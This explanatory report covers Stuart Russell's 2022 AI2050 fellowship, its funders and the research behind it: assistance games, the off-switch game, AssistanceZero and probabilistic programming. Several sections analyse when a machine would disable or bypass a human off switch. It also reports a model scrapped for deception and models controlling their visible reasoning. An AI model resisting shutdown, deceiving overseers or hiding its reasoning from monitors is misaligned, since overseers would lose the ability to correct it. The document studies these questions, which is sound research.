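# Stuart Russell's AI2050 Senior Fellowship (2022)

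## The AI2050 programme and the award to Russell

In February 2022 Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, became one of the first five Senior Fellows of AI2050, a programme that funds research to make artificial intelligence (AI) benefit society by 2050. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced the programme and the award together on 16 February. It described Russell's project as work on probabilistic programming, intended to make AI easier to interpret, provably safe and better at its tasks. In probabilistic programming, a researcher writes a model of uncertain events as a computer program, and a general algorithm then infers the likely causes of the observed data. Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, the funder's profile of him, describes the project at greater length. *Schmidt Futures Launches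 AI2050 to Protect Our Human Future* (2022), a notice from Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes it in one sentence.

None of the three descriptions mentions assistance games, the main basis of Russell's reputation in AI safety. An assistance game is a formal model in which a machine must serve a person's preferences but does not know them, so it learns about them from what the person does. Other backers funded that work, while Schmidt Futures offered money for a different line of research.

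### Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell received a degree in physics from Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 1986, then joined the Berkeley faculty. Many students first encounter Russell's name through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook written with Peter Norvig. According to Carnegie Corporation's *Stuart Russell*, over 1,375 universities in 119 countries have used it. Russell's research has covered machine learning, planning and probabilistic reasoning, and applied problems such as tracking many moving objects at once and monitoring seismic events worldwide. In 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual radio series, and received an OBE. The Bennett School's *Stuart Russell* also lists fellowship of the Royal Society and membership of the US National Academy of Engineering among Russell's honours.

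Russell also directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic centre for AI safety that opened at Berkeley in 2016. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm that their makers did not intend. CHAI's three-sentence notice about the fellowship gives the size of the whole programme but not Russell's share.

### The programme

Schmidt Futures describes its method as betting early on exceptional people, though Russell was already an established professor. The Schmidts committed $125 million to AI2050 over five years. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, conceived the programme with James Manyika, and the two co-chair it. It grew partly out of *The Age of AI*, a book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher, and partly out of an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI and society that Manyika edited.

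The programme starts from a thought experiment in which it is 2050 and AI has turned out very well for society. The co-chairs ask researchers which problems people solved, and which opportunities they took, to get there. The co-chairs drew up a working list of "hard problems" from conversations with other experts, published it on the day of the launch and promised to update it often. The programme uses the list to guide its funding. Schmidt Sciences sorts the problems broadly into the technical capabilities of AI, its responsible deployment, and its use for the benefit of society.

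The funder's profile lists Russell's hard problem as "Capabilities". The heading suits his project, though it is unexpected for someone whose stated concerns include autonomous weapons and the long-term relation between AI and humanity. Russell proposed to develop another way of building general-purpose AI that would combine probabilistic programs with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. In this plan, safety is a property of the resulting systems.

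Schmidt Sciences, which grew out of the science work of Schmidt Futures and dates its founding to 2024, now runs AI2050. According to its *FAQs*, it is a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a private foundation. Private foundations in the United States must itemise their grants in public tax returns, so the fund's returns are a place to look for the size of Russell's award.

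The other four Senior Fellows of 2022 came from several disciplines:

- Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford.
- Percy Liang, also at Stanford, studies foundation models, the very large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.
- Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, works on "liquid" neural networks, a family of algorithms that takes its inspiration from the brain.
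- John Tasioulas directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford.

In a CNBC report that NBC San Diego carried at the time of the launch, Rediet Abebe appears among the first fellows with Russell, for a project on using AI to measure and reduce socioeconomic inequality. Abebe told CNBC that she had declined both the award and the fellowship and had asked for her name to be removed from consideration. The report doesn't include a reason for her refusal. Abebe is not among the five fellows in the Schmidt Futures release, and Schmidt Futures again gave the size of the first group as five when it announced its second group of Senior Fellows in 2023.

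### The sum and the terms

Schmidt Sciences gives Senior Fellows a two-year award for specific projects, which it describes as ambitious, interdisciplinary and often hard to fund from traditional sources. It generally reserves five such awards a year and makes more when the candidates are strong. If the first cohort had the same terms, Russell's award ran into 2024. Schmidt Futures said in 2023 that fellows might be eligible for further support as their research developed, so his funding could have continued beyond the two years.

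Schmidt Futures did not say in 2022 how much Russell or any other individual would receive, and it gave no total for the five Senior Fellows. Its profile of Russell gives no amount, and his entry in its directory of grantees lists only a year, a programme, an institution and a biography.

The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022) covers the calendar year 2021, when the foundation paid out $35.7 million in grants. Its only payment to Berkeley was $1,308,463 for the "Schmidt Center DS4E", a separate venture in data science and the environment. Russell's award became public in February 2022, so the 2021 payments might not include it, but the return also lists grants approved for future payment. At the end of 2021 there were six of these, totalling $1,765,000, and none was for Berkeley. The foundation had therefore not yet recorded Russell's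 fellowship as a commitment.

Any payment from the foundation should appear in its returns for 2022 and later, when its giving grew quickly. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* lists charitable disbursements of $60.2 million in 2021, $160.4 million in 2022 and $254.7 million in 2023. These totals cover all the foundation's work, from climate modelling to scholarships for teenagers, and don't show how much, if any, went to Russell.

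Granted AI, an online database of grants, lists a 2023 payment of $558,000 from the foundation to the H3D Foundation in Cape Town for "2023 AI2050 Senior Fellow: K.C." The initials fit Kelly Chibale of the University of Cape Town, who joined the programme that year. A payment for Russell's work would probably have gone to the Regents of the University of California and also been listed under initials. The database lists a 2023 grant of $3.8 million to Berkeley, but it is again for the Schmidt Center. There may be another, since the database seems to show only one grant for each recipient. Nothing in these records links a specific amount to Russell.

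The announcements for other cohorts give a sense of scale:

| Cohort | Fellows | Money on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, February 2022 | 5, including Russell | No figure |
| Early career, November 2022 | 15 | Up to $4 million |
| Senior, 2023 | 7 | Up to $7 million |
| Both levels, 2024 | 25 | Up to $12 million |
| Both levels, 2025 | 28 (21 early career, 7 senior) | More than $18 million |

The figures come from Schmidt Futures (2022) for the early career fellows, the 2023 release for the second group of Senior Fellows, Schmidt Sciences for 2024, and Hintsa (2025), *Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Sheila McIlraith awarded AI2050 fellowships*, for the latest group. An even split in 2023 would have given each Senior Fellow $1 million, which is the nearest comparison to Russell's case but still a poor guide, because the $7 million was a ceiling and the programme was a year older. Awards may well also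 differ with the cost of the work, and that cohort included an artist, a chemist and a computer scientist. Chibale's $558,000 could be the first instalment of an award close to the average or the whole of a smaller one.

The amounts offered in the table total about $41 million, a third of the Schmidts' original commitment. The first five Senior Fellows account for some of the rest, but their share cannot be calculated because the programme also has running costs and can extend support to existing fellows.

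### Russell's other funders

By 2022 Russell already had substantial philanthropic funding, most of it through CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre under his leadership. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that treats advanced AI as a possible source of global catastrophe, hoped that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to enter. It renewed its support in 2021 with a grant of more than $11 million. The amount of Russell's AI2050 award is not public. It would not be directly comparable to these grants, because they went to an institution with many researchers and projects, whereas AI2050 chose a person and a project.

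Russell also received a personal award for his better-known work when Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, made him an Andrew Carnegie Fellow in 2019. His project was titled "Provably Beneficial AI", his name for AI that people are demonstrably better off having. Carnegie's fellowship is more likely than Schmidt's to have supported the research behind assistance games.

The claim that AI2050 pays for work that is hard to fund is believable for Russell's project, though not for Russell himself, who had clearly been able to raise money through these earlier grants. Open Philanthropy had paid for a safety centre and Carnegie for provably beneficial AI, but neither had set out to fund a new foundation for general-purpose AI in probabilistic programs. By 2022 most of the field's money and attention were on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data.

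### The donors' interests

Both co-chairs had close ties to Google when they made the award. Schmidt had run the company and still had a large stake in its parent, Alphabet. *Risk Capital in Action*, a March 2022 profile of the couple's giving, cites a 2019 securities filing that put the stake at roughly 4 million class C shares, with about 360,000 more in stock options. CNBC reported that Manyika had just become Google's head of technology and society. Schmidt Futures did not mention Google in its release. It introduced Schmidt as the co-founder of Schmidt Futures and former chair of the US National Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Manyika as the editor of the *Daedalus* issue and an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019.

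Schmidt also had a public position on how fast the United States should move on AI. In 2021 the commission warned that China could soon overtake the country as the leading AI power, and the Schmidts' foundation spent $2 million on the Special Competitive Studies Project, which recommends ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other technologies.

A former head of Google and a serving Google executive led a programme that paid a prominent critic of the way large technology companies build AI. One worry is that donors with a stake in the industry may steer research towards questions that suit it. Another is that a critic who takes their money may become milder.

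On the first, the choice of project counts in the donors' favour. Schmidt Sciences calls Russell's approach a safer and more controllable "alternative bet to modern deep learning", the technology on which Google's AI products depend. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist whom CNBC asked about the new programme, complained that the technology giants were too intent on huge and costly models, and wanted more investment in systems that people can interpret. Russell's project addresses at least the second concern. This is limited evidence of the donors' independence, though. The same cohort included Liang's work on improving foundation models, so the programme also backed the dominant approach, and long-range research on programming languages does Google no harm in the meantime. A grant to campaign for strict regulation would have been a stronger test.

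The second worry is about Russell's conduct, and the best evidence on it is what he said in public after 2022. Neither Schmidt Futures nor CHAI discussed the co-chairs' ties to Google when they announced the fellowship. CNBC identified both men by their Google posts but reported no objection to those ties and no comment from either man about them. Abebe's refusal does not show that she objected to the ties, since she may have had any number of reasons for it. The financial interest is a matter of record, but there is no documented case of the donors using it to influence Russell's work.

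## Provably beneficial AI and assistance games

### The standard model and the three principles

By the time Schmidt Futures chose Russell, he was best known for arguing that AI research rests on a mistaken design, which he calls the standard model. In this model, a person specifies an objective, such as winning a chess game or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it, on the assumption that the objective is complete and correct. Russell grants that this worked well in laboratories. In an October 2026 interview, reported in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he gave the example of a robot that can only drive around a lab. People can safely order it to go to the lift because they can foresee most of what it might do.

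The design fails when a machine has a much wider range of actions and the objective leaves something out. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food, drink and family. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler example from Russell's textbook. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A better optimiser would not help, because the robot is already maximising its reward. An off switch may not help either. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so almost any fixed objective gives a machine a reason to disable the switch.

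In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book, Russell proposed to build machines on three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here means everything people care about in how the future goes. Russell calls this kind of AI provably beneficial, though any such proof depends on stated assumptions. CHAI's *Our Research* gives the centre's purpose as "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles".

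### Assistance games

The assistance game is the mathematical form of these principles. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from behaviour by assuming that the person pursues them efficiently. A robot that adopted those goals as its own would be of little use. For example, after watching its owner drink coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the machine always aims to increase the person's reward, and it learns what that reward depends on.

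The game has two players, a person and a machine, and the following parts:

- a set of states *s* that the world can be in
- a set of actions *h* for the person and a set of actions *m* for the machine
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward function r(s, h, m; θ), which both players share and in which the parameter θ represents the person's preferences
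- a prior P(s₀, θ), the probability distribution over starting states and preferences from which both players begin
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

At the start only the person learns θ. At each step both players observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total reward, Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ). The machine never sees θ, so it starts from the prior and revises its belief as it watches the person.

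Because the person and the machine share a reward, the person gains by teaching the machine what she prefers. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the machine initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the person ignores the machine, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The machine infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but a machine that interprets this as near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50. The best choice for a person acting alone can therefore teach the machine poorly, and a machine that expects people to act as if it weren't there will misinterpret their choices.

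### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of whether a machine built this way would let a person switch it off to one decision. The machine is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

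Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.7 to the action being worth +10 and 0.3 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The machine does best to wait, even though the action is probably good, because her decision depends on information the machine lacks.

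But the person may make mistakes. If she errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This falls below 1, the value of acting, once *e* exceeds 6/13, about 0.46. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.5, and the machine does better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a less harsh model of error, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong. They compare the harsher case to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

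Their main theorem concerns a person who makes no mistakes. It assumes that:

- the machine's sole objective is the person's utility
- the person knows what the action is worth to her and allows it exactly when that value isn't negative
- the machine's initial belief matches the distribution from which the value is drawn
- there is one round, waiting costs nothing, and the machine does what it announced

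Under these assumptions, waiting is at least as good as either of the other two options. If the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better, by 6 in the example.

"Provably" applies only to that conditional statement. The theorem establishes an incentive within a model, and the person in the example is better off by 7 with the machine than with it switched off. The theorem doesn't show how to build a machine with the required objective, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. The funder's account of Russell's fellowship project uses "provably safe" in a different sense, which relies on formal verification.

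Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. It is hard to correct if it has too little uncertainty, but making it as unsure as possible for the sake of safety would make it ineffective, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### Objections to the approach

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, call their main objection the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because people know something it doesn't could do better still by learning what they know. According to *updated deference*, it would then have no further reason to defer. The numbers above support this. If the machine watches the person until it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a faultless person is worth 9.9.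 The advantage of waiting has shrunk from 6 to 0.2, and a 2% error rate is enough to eliminate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related point. If the machine has another way to learn the person's preferences, it may do best to disable the switch, learn them, and only then decide.

One reply is that a good assistant should behave this way. If the machine has learned what the person wants, overruling her mistakes serves her, as it does in the toddler's car. This reply works only if the machine has learned correctly. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such a machine would consult people only about the colour.

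Another reply is that preferences change, so a machine may never finish learning them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change from round to round. But the sequence of preferences is set before play begins, so the paper doesn't cover cases where a machine changes what people want.

The problem in the paperclip story is a wrong prior, and a wrong model of the person does similar damage. Suppose she errs one time in ten but the machine models her as guessing. Waiting is actually worth 5.7, but the machine estimates its value at 0.5 and acts without waiting. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Ryan Carey showed that a machine with a mistaken prior about human values or rationality can still resist correction within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine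 might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

Theorists have responded by relaxing the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the machine will do for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a faster way to solve assistance games that also doesn't require the person to be rational. Both results extend the theory to more kinds of people, but the machine still needs a roughly accurate account of what kind of person it is dealing with, which neither result provides.

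A further difficulty came from Russell's own group. The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows, which is least plausible for the powerful systems that cause the most concern. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption. In their main example a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

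| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So the best machine sometimes bypasses the switch, even when the person is perfectly rational and fully shares its goal. Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring remains optimal when the machine's observations add nothing to what the person's observations already reveal. Counterintuitively, telling the person more can make the machine wait less, as it does in a variant with three operating systems. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which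 Russell also co-authored, proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person sees.

When the machine bypasses the person, she comes out ahead only if the payoffs capture everything she cares about, and Garber and colleagues point out that they may not. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead specifies a small set of utilities that guarantees corrigibility, meaning that the machine accepts correction and shutdown, in an adapted version of the same game. This guarantee comes from what the designers write into the objective, whereas Russell had hoped to get it from uncertainty alone.

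The theory is weakest when a machine must serve many people. The standard game has one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups with competing aims to later work. If an action is worth +10 to one person and −20 to another, even exact knowledge of both values doesn't determine whether a machine should take it. *Vision* (2026), on assistants that serve several users, suggests keeping each person's preferences separate from the procedure for reconciling them. The assistant could then point out a disagreement, offer a compromise that is easy to undo, or follow a rule the household has already agreed on. This seems workable for a household, but a society has no such agreed rule, and making a machine uncertain about preferences doesn't provide one.

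### AssistanceZero

It was unclear whether assistance games could be used in practice, because planning under uncertainty about the goal takes a great deal of computation. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), with Russell again a co-author, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each correct change to a block earns a point while each wrong one loses a point.

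PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, but they warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score, but an assistant does not know the person's plan or next move, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict both and searches using those predictions.

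It also needs a simulated person to train with. Simulated players that only maximised their reward built much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. In practice, this helps somewhat with the objection about wrong human models, at least where people's behaviour is easy to record.

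Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants modelled on the usual ways of training AI. One learned to predict a builder's actions, as code-completion tools do. The other went on to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, an early stage in the training of chatbots. With the simulated person, the averages were:

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant |
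|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

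These results do much to answer the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve. They are weaker evidence that the approach beats current practice, because the researchers didn't compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a system's answers guide its training. Such ratings are hard to give in Minecraft, where a single action may be one step to the left. The experiment also didn't test the safety argument, because the plan was always a house, the scoring was exact, and nobody had a reason to switch the assistant off. The researchers only sketch how the approach could work for language models, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task is done.

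AI2050 is not listed as a funder of this work. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI, a National Science Foundation grant to Anca Dragan, and fellowships held by two of the students. Open Philanthropy also supported the original off-switch paper. Garber and colleagues give CHAI as their affiliation but name no funder in the main text, so it isn't clear who funded their work.

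### Perfect alignment

In early October 2026, Russell said that perfect alignment between AI and people is unattainable. OpenAI had just scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for its article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA, he said he had first used the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, and they imagine alignment as a job they can finish before leaving the system to run by itself.

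It follows from Russell's three principles that a machine will always have some uncertainty about people's preferences, because people can't write them down in full and the machine has only their behaviour to go on. Russell's design relies on that uncertainty, which gives the machine a reason to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine certain of a person's preferences will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake, so a machine certain that it was perfectly aligned would have no reason to let a fallible person switch it off.

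## Probabilistic programming: the funded project and its papers

The "provably safe" AI of Russell's AI2050 project would come with a proof that it meets a written specification, for instance that a delivery robot never exceeds walking pace or enters a stairwell. The proof doesn't depend on what people want, so the robot could meet the specification and still block a fire exit because nobody had thought to rule that out. A provably beneficial robot should leave the exit clear, since it serves people's preferences without fully knowing them, but it doesn't come with a list of things it will never do.

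### What Russell proposed

Russell wants AI to be "well-founded". In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview, he explains that people should be able to understand rigorously how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. He hoped to show that such AI can be powerful as well as safe, and so draw effort away from the "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems" of the large technology firms.

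The plan combines probabilistic programming languages, a theory of how to build intelligent agents from components, and formal verification. Russell's partners are his Berkeley colleagues Sanjit Seshia, who specializes in formal methods, and Alvin Cheung, who works on databases and programming languages. Schmidt Sciences names them but doesn't describe their roles.

The argument for the plan has three premises: general-purpose AI must have knowledge and be able to reason with it, probabilistic programs can hold that knowledge, and people can check the parts of such a program because each has a clear meaning. If all three are true, AI built from probabilistic programs can be both capable and safe.

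### How a probabilistic program reasons

Global seismic monitoring, one of Russell's research fields, provides a small example. Suppose a seismic event has a prior probability of 0.01 in a given period. Each station detects a real event with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05 when there is none. The program, only a few lines long, randomly draws whether an event happens, then draws whether each station raises an alarm, with a probability that depends on whether there was an event.

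If one station raises an alarm, and nothing is known about the others, the probability of a real event is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

so the alarm is probably false. If two stations with independent errors both raise an alarm, the probability is

0.01 × 0.9² / (0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.77

If the second station stays silent, the probability drops to about 2%.

A general algorithm can find these answers without anyone doing the algebra. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) describes the simplest one, likelihood weighting, as "guess and check". The algorithm runs the program to guess whether there was an event, and weights each guess by how probable it makes the observed alarms. In 10,000 runs, about 100 guesses include an event, and each gets a weight of 0.81 when both stations have raised an alarm. The other 9,900 get 0.0025 each. The totals are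 81 and about 25, so the probability of an event is again 77%.

A programming language is useful when the number of events is unknown, but adds little to Bayes' rule when there is only one possible event. Two alarms might come from one earthquake, two earthquakes, an earthquake and a passing lorry, or two lorries. These explanations involve different numbers of unknown quantities, so no fixed list of variables fits them all. A program can draw the number of events first, then loop over them and give each a time, a place and a magnitude. The inference algorithm stays the same when the model changes.

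Guess and check is slow because it must get every unknown roughly right in the same run. With ten unknowns and a one-in-ten chance of a good guess for each, only one run in ten billion gets them all right.

### SMCP3

Sequential Monte Carlo methods reduce this problem by processing the data piece by piece. They keep a population of hypotheses, weight each by how well it accounts for the latest data, then copy the good ones and drop the poor ones. *SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos and colleagues, 2023), which Russell co-authored, gave users more control over how the hypotheses change by letting them write another probabilistic program that revises each hypothesis when new data arrive. In a seismic network, this program might merge two supposed earthquakes into one after data arrive from a third station.

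Such revisions would bias the answer unless the weights corrected for them. SMCP3 therefore pairs a forward program K, which turns an old hypothesis x into a new one x′, with a backward program L, which proposes how to get back. In the simplest case the method multiplies a hypothesis's weight by

p_new(x′) L(x | x′) / [p_old(x) K(x′ | x)]

where p_old and p_new are the joint probabilities of a hypothesis and the data, before and after the latest observation.

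The seismic example shows the correction at work. Suppose a crude forward program tosses a coin when the second alarm arrives and, on heads, switches a hypothesis between "event" and "no event". The backward program does the same. Without weights, half the hypotheses would end up as "event" whatever the data. The formula gives these weights instead:

| Before the second alarm | After it | Weight |
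|---|---|---|
| Event | Event | 0.90 |
| No event | Event | 0.16 |
| Event | No event | 0.28 |
| No event | No event | 0.05 |

Before the second alarm, 15% of the hypotheses were "event". Once weighted, the share is 77%, as it should be.

A realistic revision program makes many random choices, and K(x′ | x) is often impossible to calculate directly. Lew and colleagues wrote software for Gen, a probabilistic programming language, that handles such programs without requiring users to derive the weights by hand. They applied it to tracking objects in three dimensions, to models of a hidden state that changes over time, and to clustering data. They found that it could give better estimates with less computation.

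CHAI's 2023 notice about the paper, *SMCP3*, connects it to assistance. A machine that tracks its own uncertainty well can tell when to act cautiously or ask a person what she wants. This is a sensible use for the method, though none of the three applications involves anyone's preferences.

### Knowledge and deep learning

Russell's example for the first premise is the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, which detects ripples in spacetime. Its inventors didn't have billions of earlier examples to learn the design from, or even one, so they reasoned from their knowledge of physics. The example makes a good case that invention takes knowledge, but it doesn't establish that a neural network can't acquire such knowledge and reason with it. One of the fellowship's own papers found a network doing something close to reasoning.

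In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether a chess network only recognises promising positions or also works out future moves. Russell advised the project and helped conceive it. The researchers studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, without its usual search program, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

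If Leela takes the rook move into account before it moves the knight, the network should contain some trace of that move. Leela holds a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a slightly altered board, then copied the values for one square into a run on the original board. Doing this midway through the network for the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

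Two further tests supported the same conclusion. Zeroing just one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how squares exchange information cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the third move's destination from Leela's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on a copy of Leela with random weights.

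Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they followed only one line of play in each. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that Leela processes several lines of play and positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

By late 2026 there was much stronger evidence that deep learning could do without Russell's alternative. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). As with the observatory, there were no earlier solutions to copy. It may still be true that AI needs knowledge, but that is no longer much reason to expect deep learning to fall short.

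These results don't address the safety half of the argument. A network can solve a hard problem without anyone understanding how, or knowing what it will do next. In *Progress Report* (2023), CHAI's account of its year, Russell cites the centre's discovery of a simple strategy that beat superhuman Go programs and that no human player would fall for. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to do so.

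*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests for look-ahead on puzzles that Leela "forgets", and argues that the network's learned leanings can override the look-ahead. Someone who had correctly identified the look-ahead could still mispredict the move. Finding the look-ahead inside the network is therefore not enough to meet Russell's definition of "well-founded", which includes knowing what a system will do.

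### Programs as a store of knowledge

The best evidence that probabilistic programs can hold useful knowledge comes from narrow fields. *Bayes3D* (2023) presents a vision system that learns the shape of a new object from a few views. It recognises objects more robustly than neural networks, with orders of magnitude less training data, and it has worked on a robot at a cluttered table. But its designers had to supply a model of how three-dimensional scenes produce images. General-purpose AI would need models of almost everything, and people can't write them all by hand.

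A machine might write the programs instead. *Diffusion On Syntax Trees For Program Synthesis* (Kapur, Jenner and Russell, 2024) describes a neural network trained to find a program that draws a given image. The network edits the program's syntax tree, which represents how the parts of the code fit together. To make training examples, the researchers took random drawing programs and usually made one to five small random changes to each, such as moving a circle from height 16 to height 10. The network learned to edit the program back towards the original, much as image generators learn to remove noise from a picture.

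Every edit follows the grammar of the drawing language, so the program is syntactically valid at each stage. The network also receives the target image and the current program's drawing as input. A language model usually generates code piece by piece without access to the code's output, which makes errors hard to correct. A second network estimates how many edits separate the program from its target, and the system uses this estimate to search among possible edits.

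Kapur and colleagues tested the system on 256 images in each of two drawing languages. In one language, they counted a program as a match if its shape overlapped the target by at least 99%. In the other, 99% of the pixels had to match almost exactly. The system found a match after drawing fewer candidate programs than two earlier methods did. In a separate test, it performed far worse when the network wasn't given its current drawing.

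This process produces a short program that a person can read and run, which suits Russell's aims. But the drawing languages were tiny, with no variables, loops or text, and Kapur and colleagues acknowledge that large language models already write complicated programs in many fields. The system also relies on a deep neural network to find the program, though people can check the program without understanding how the system found it.

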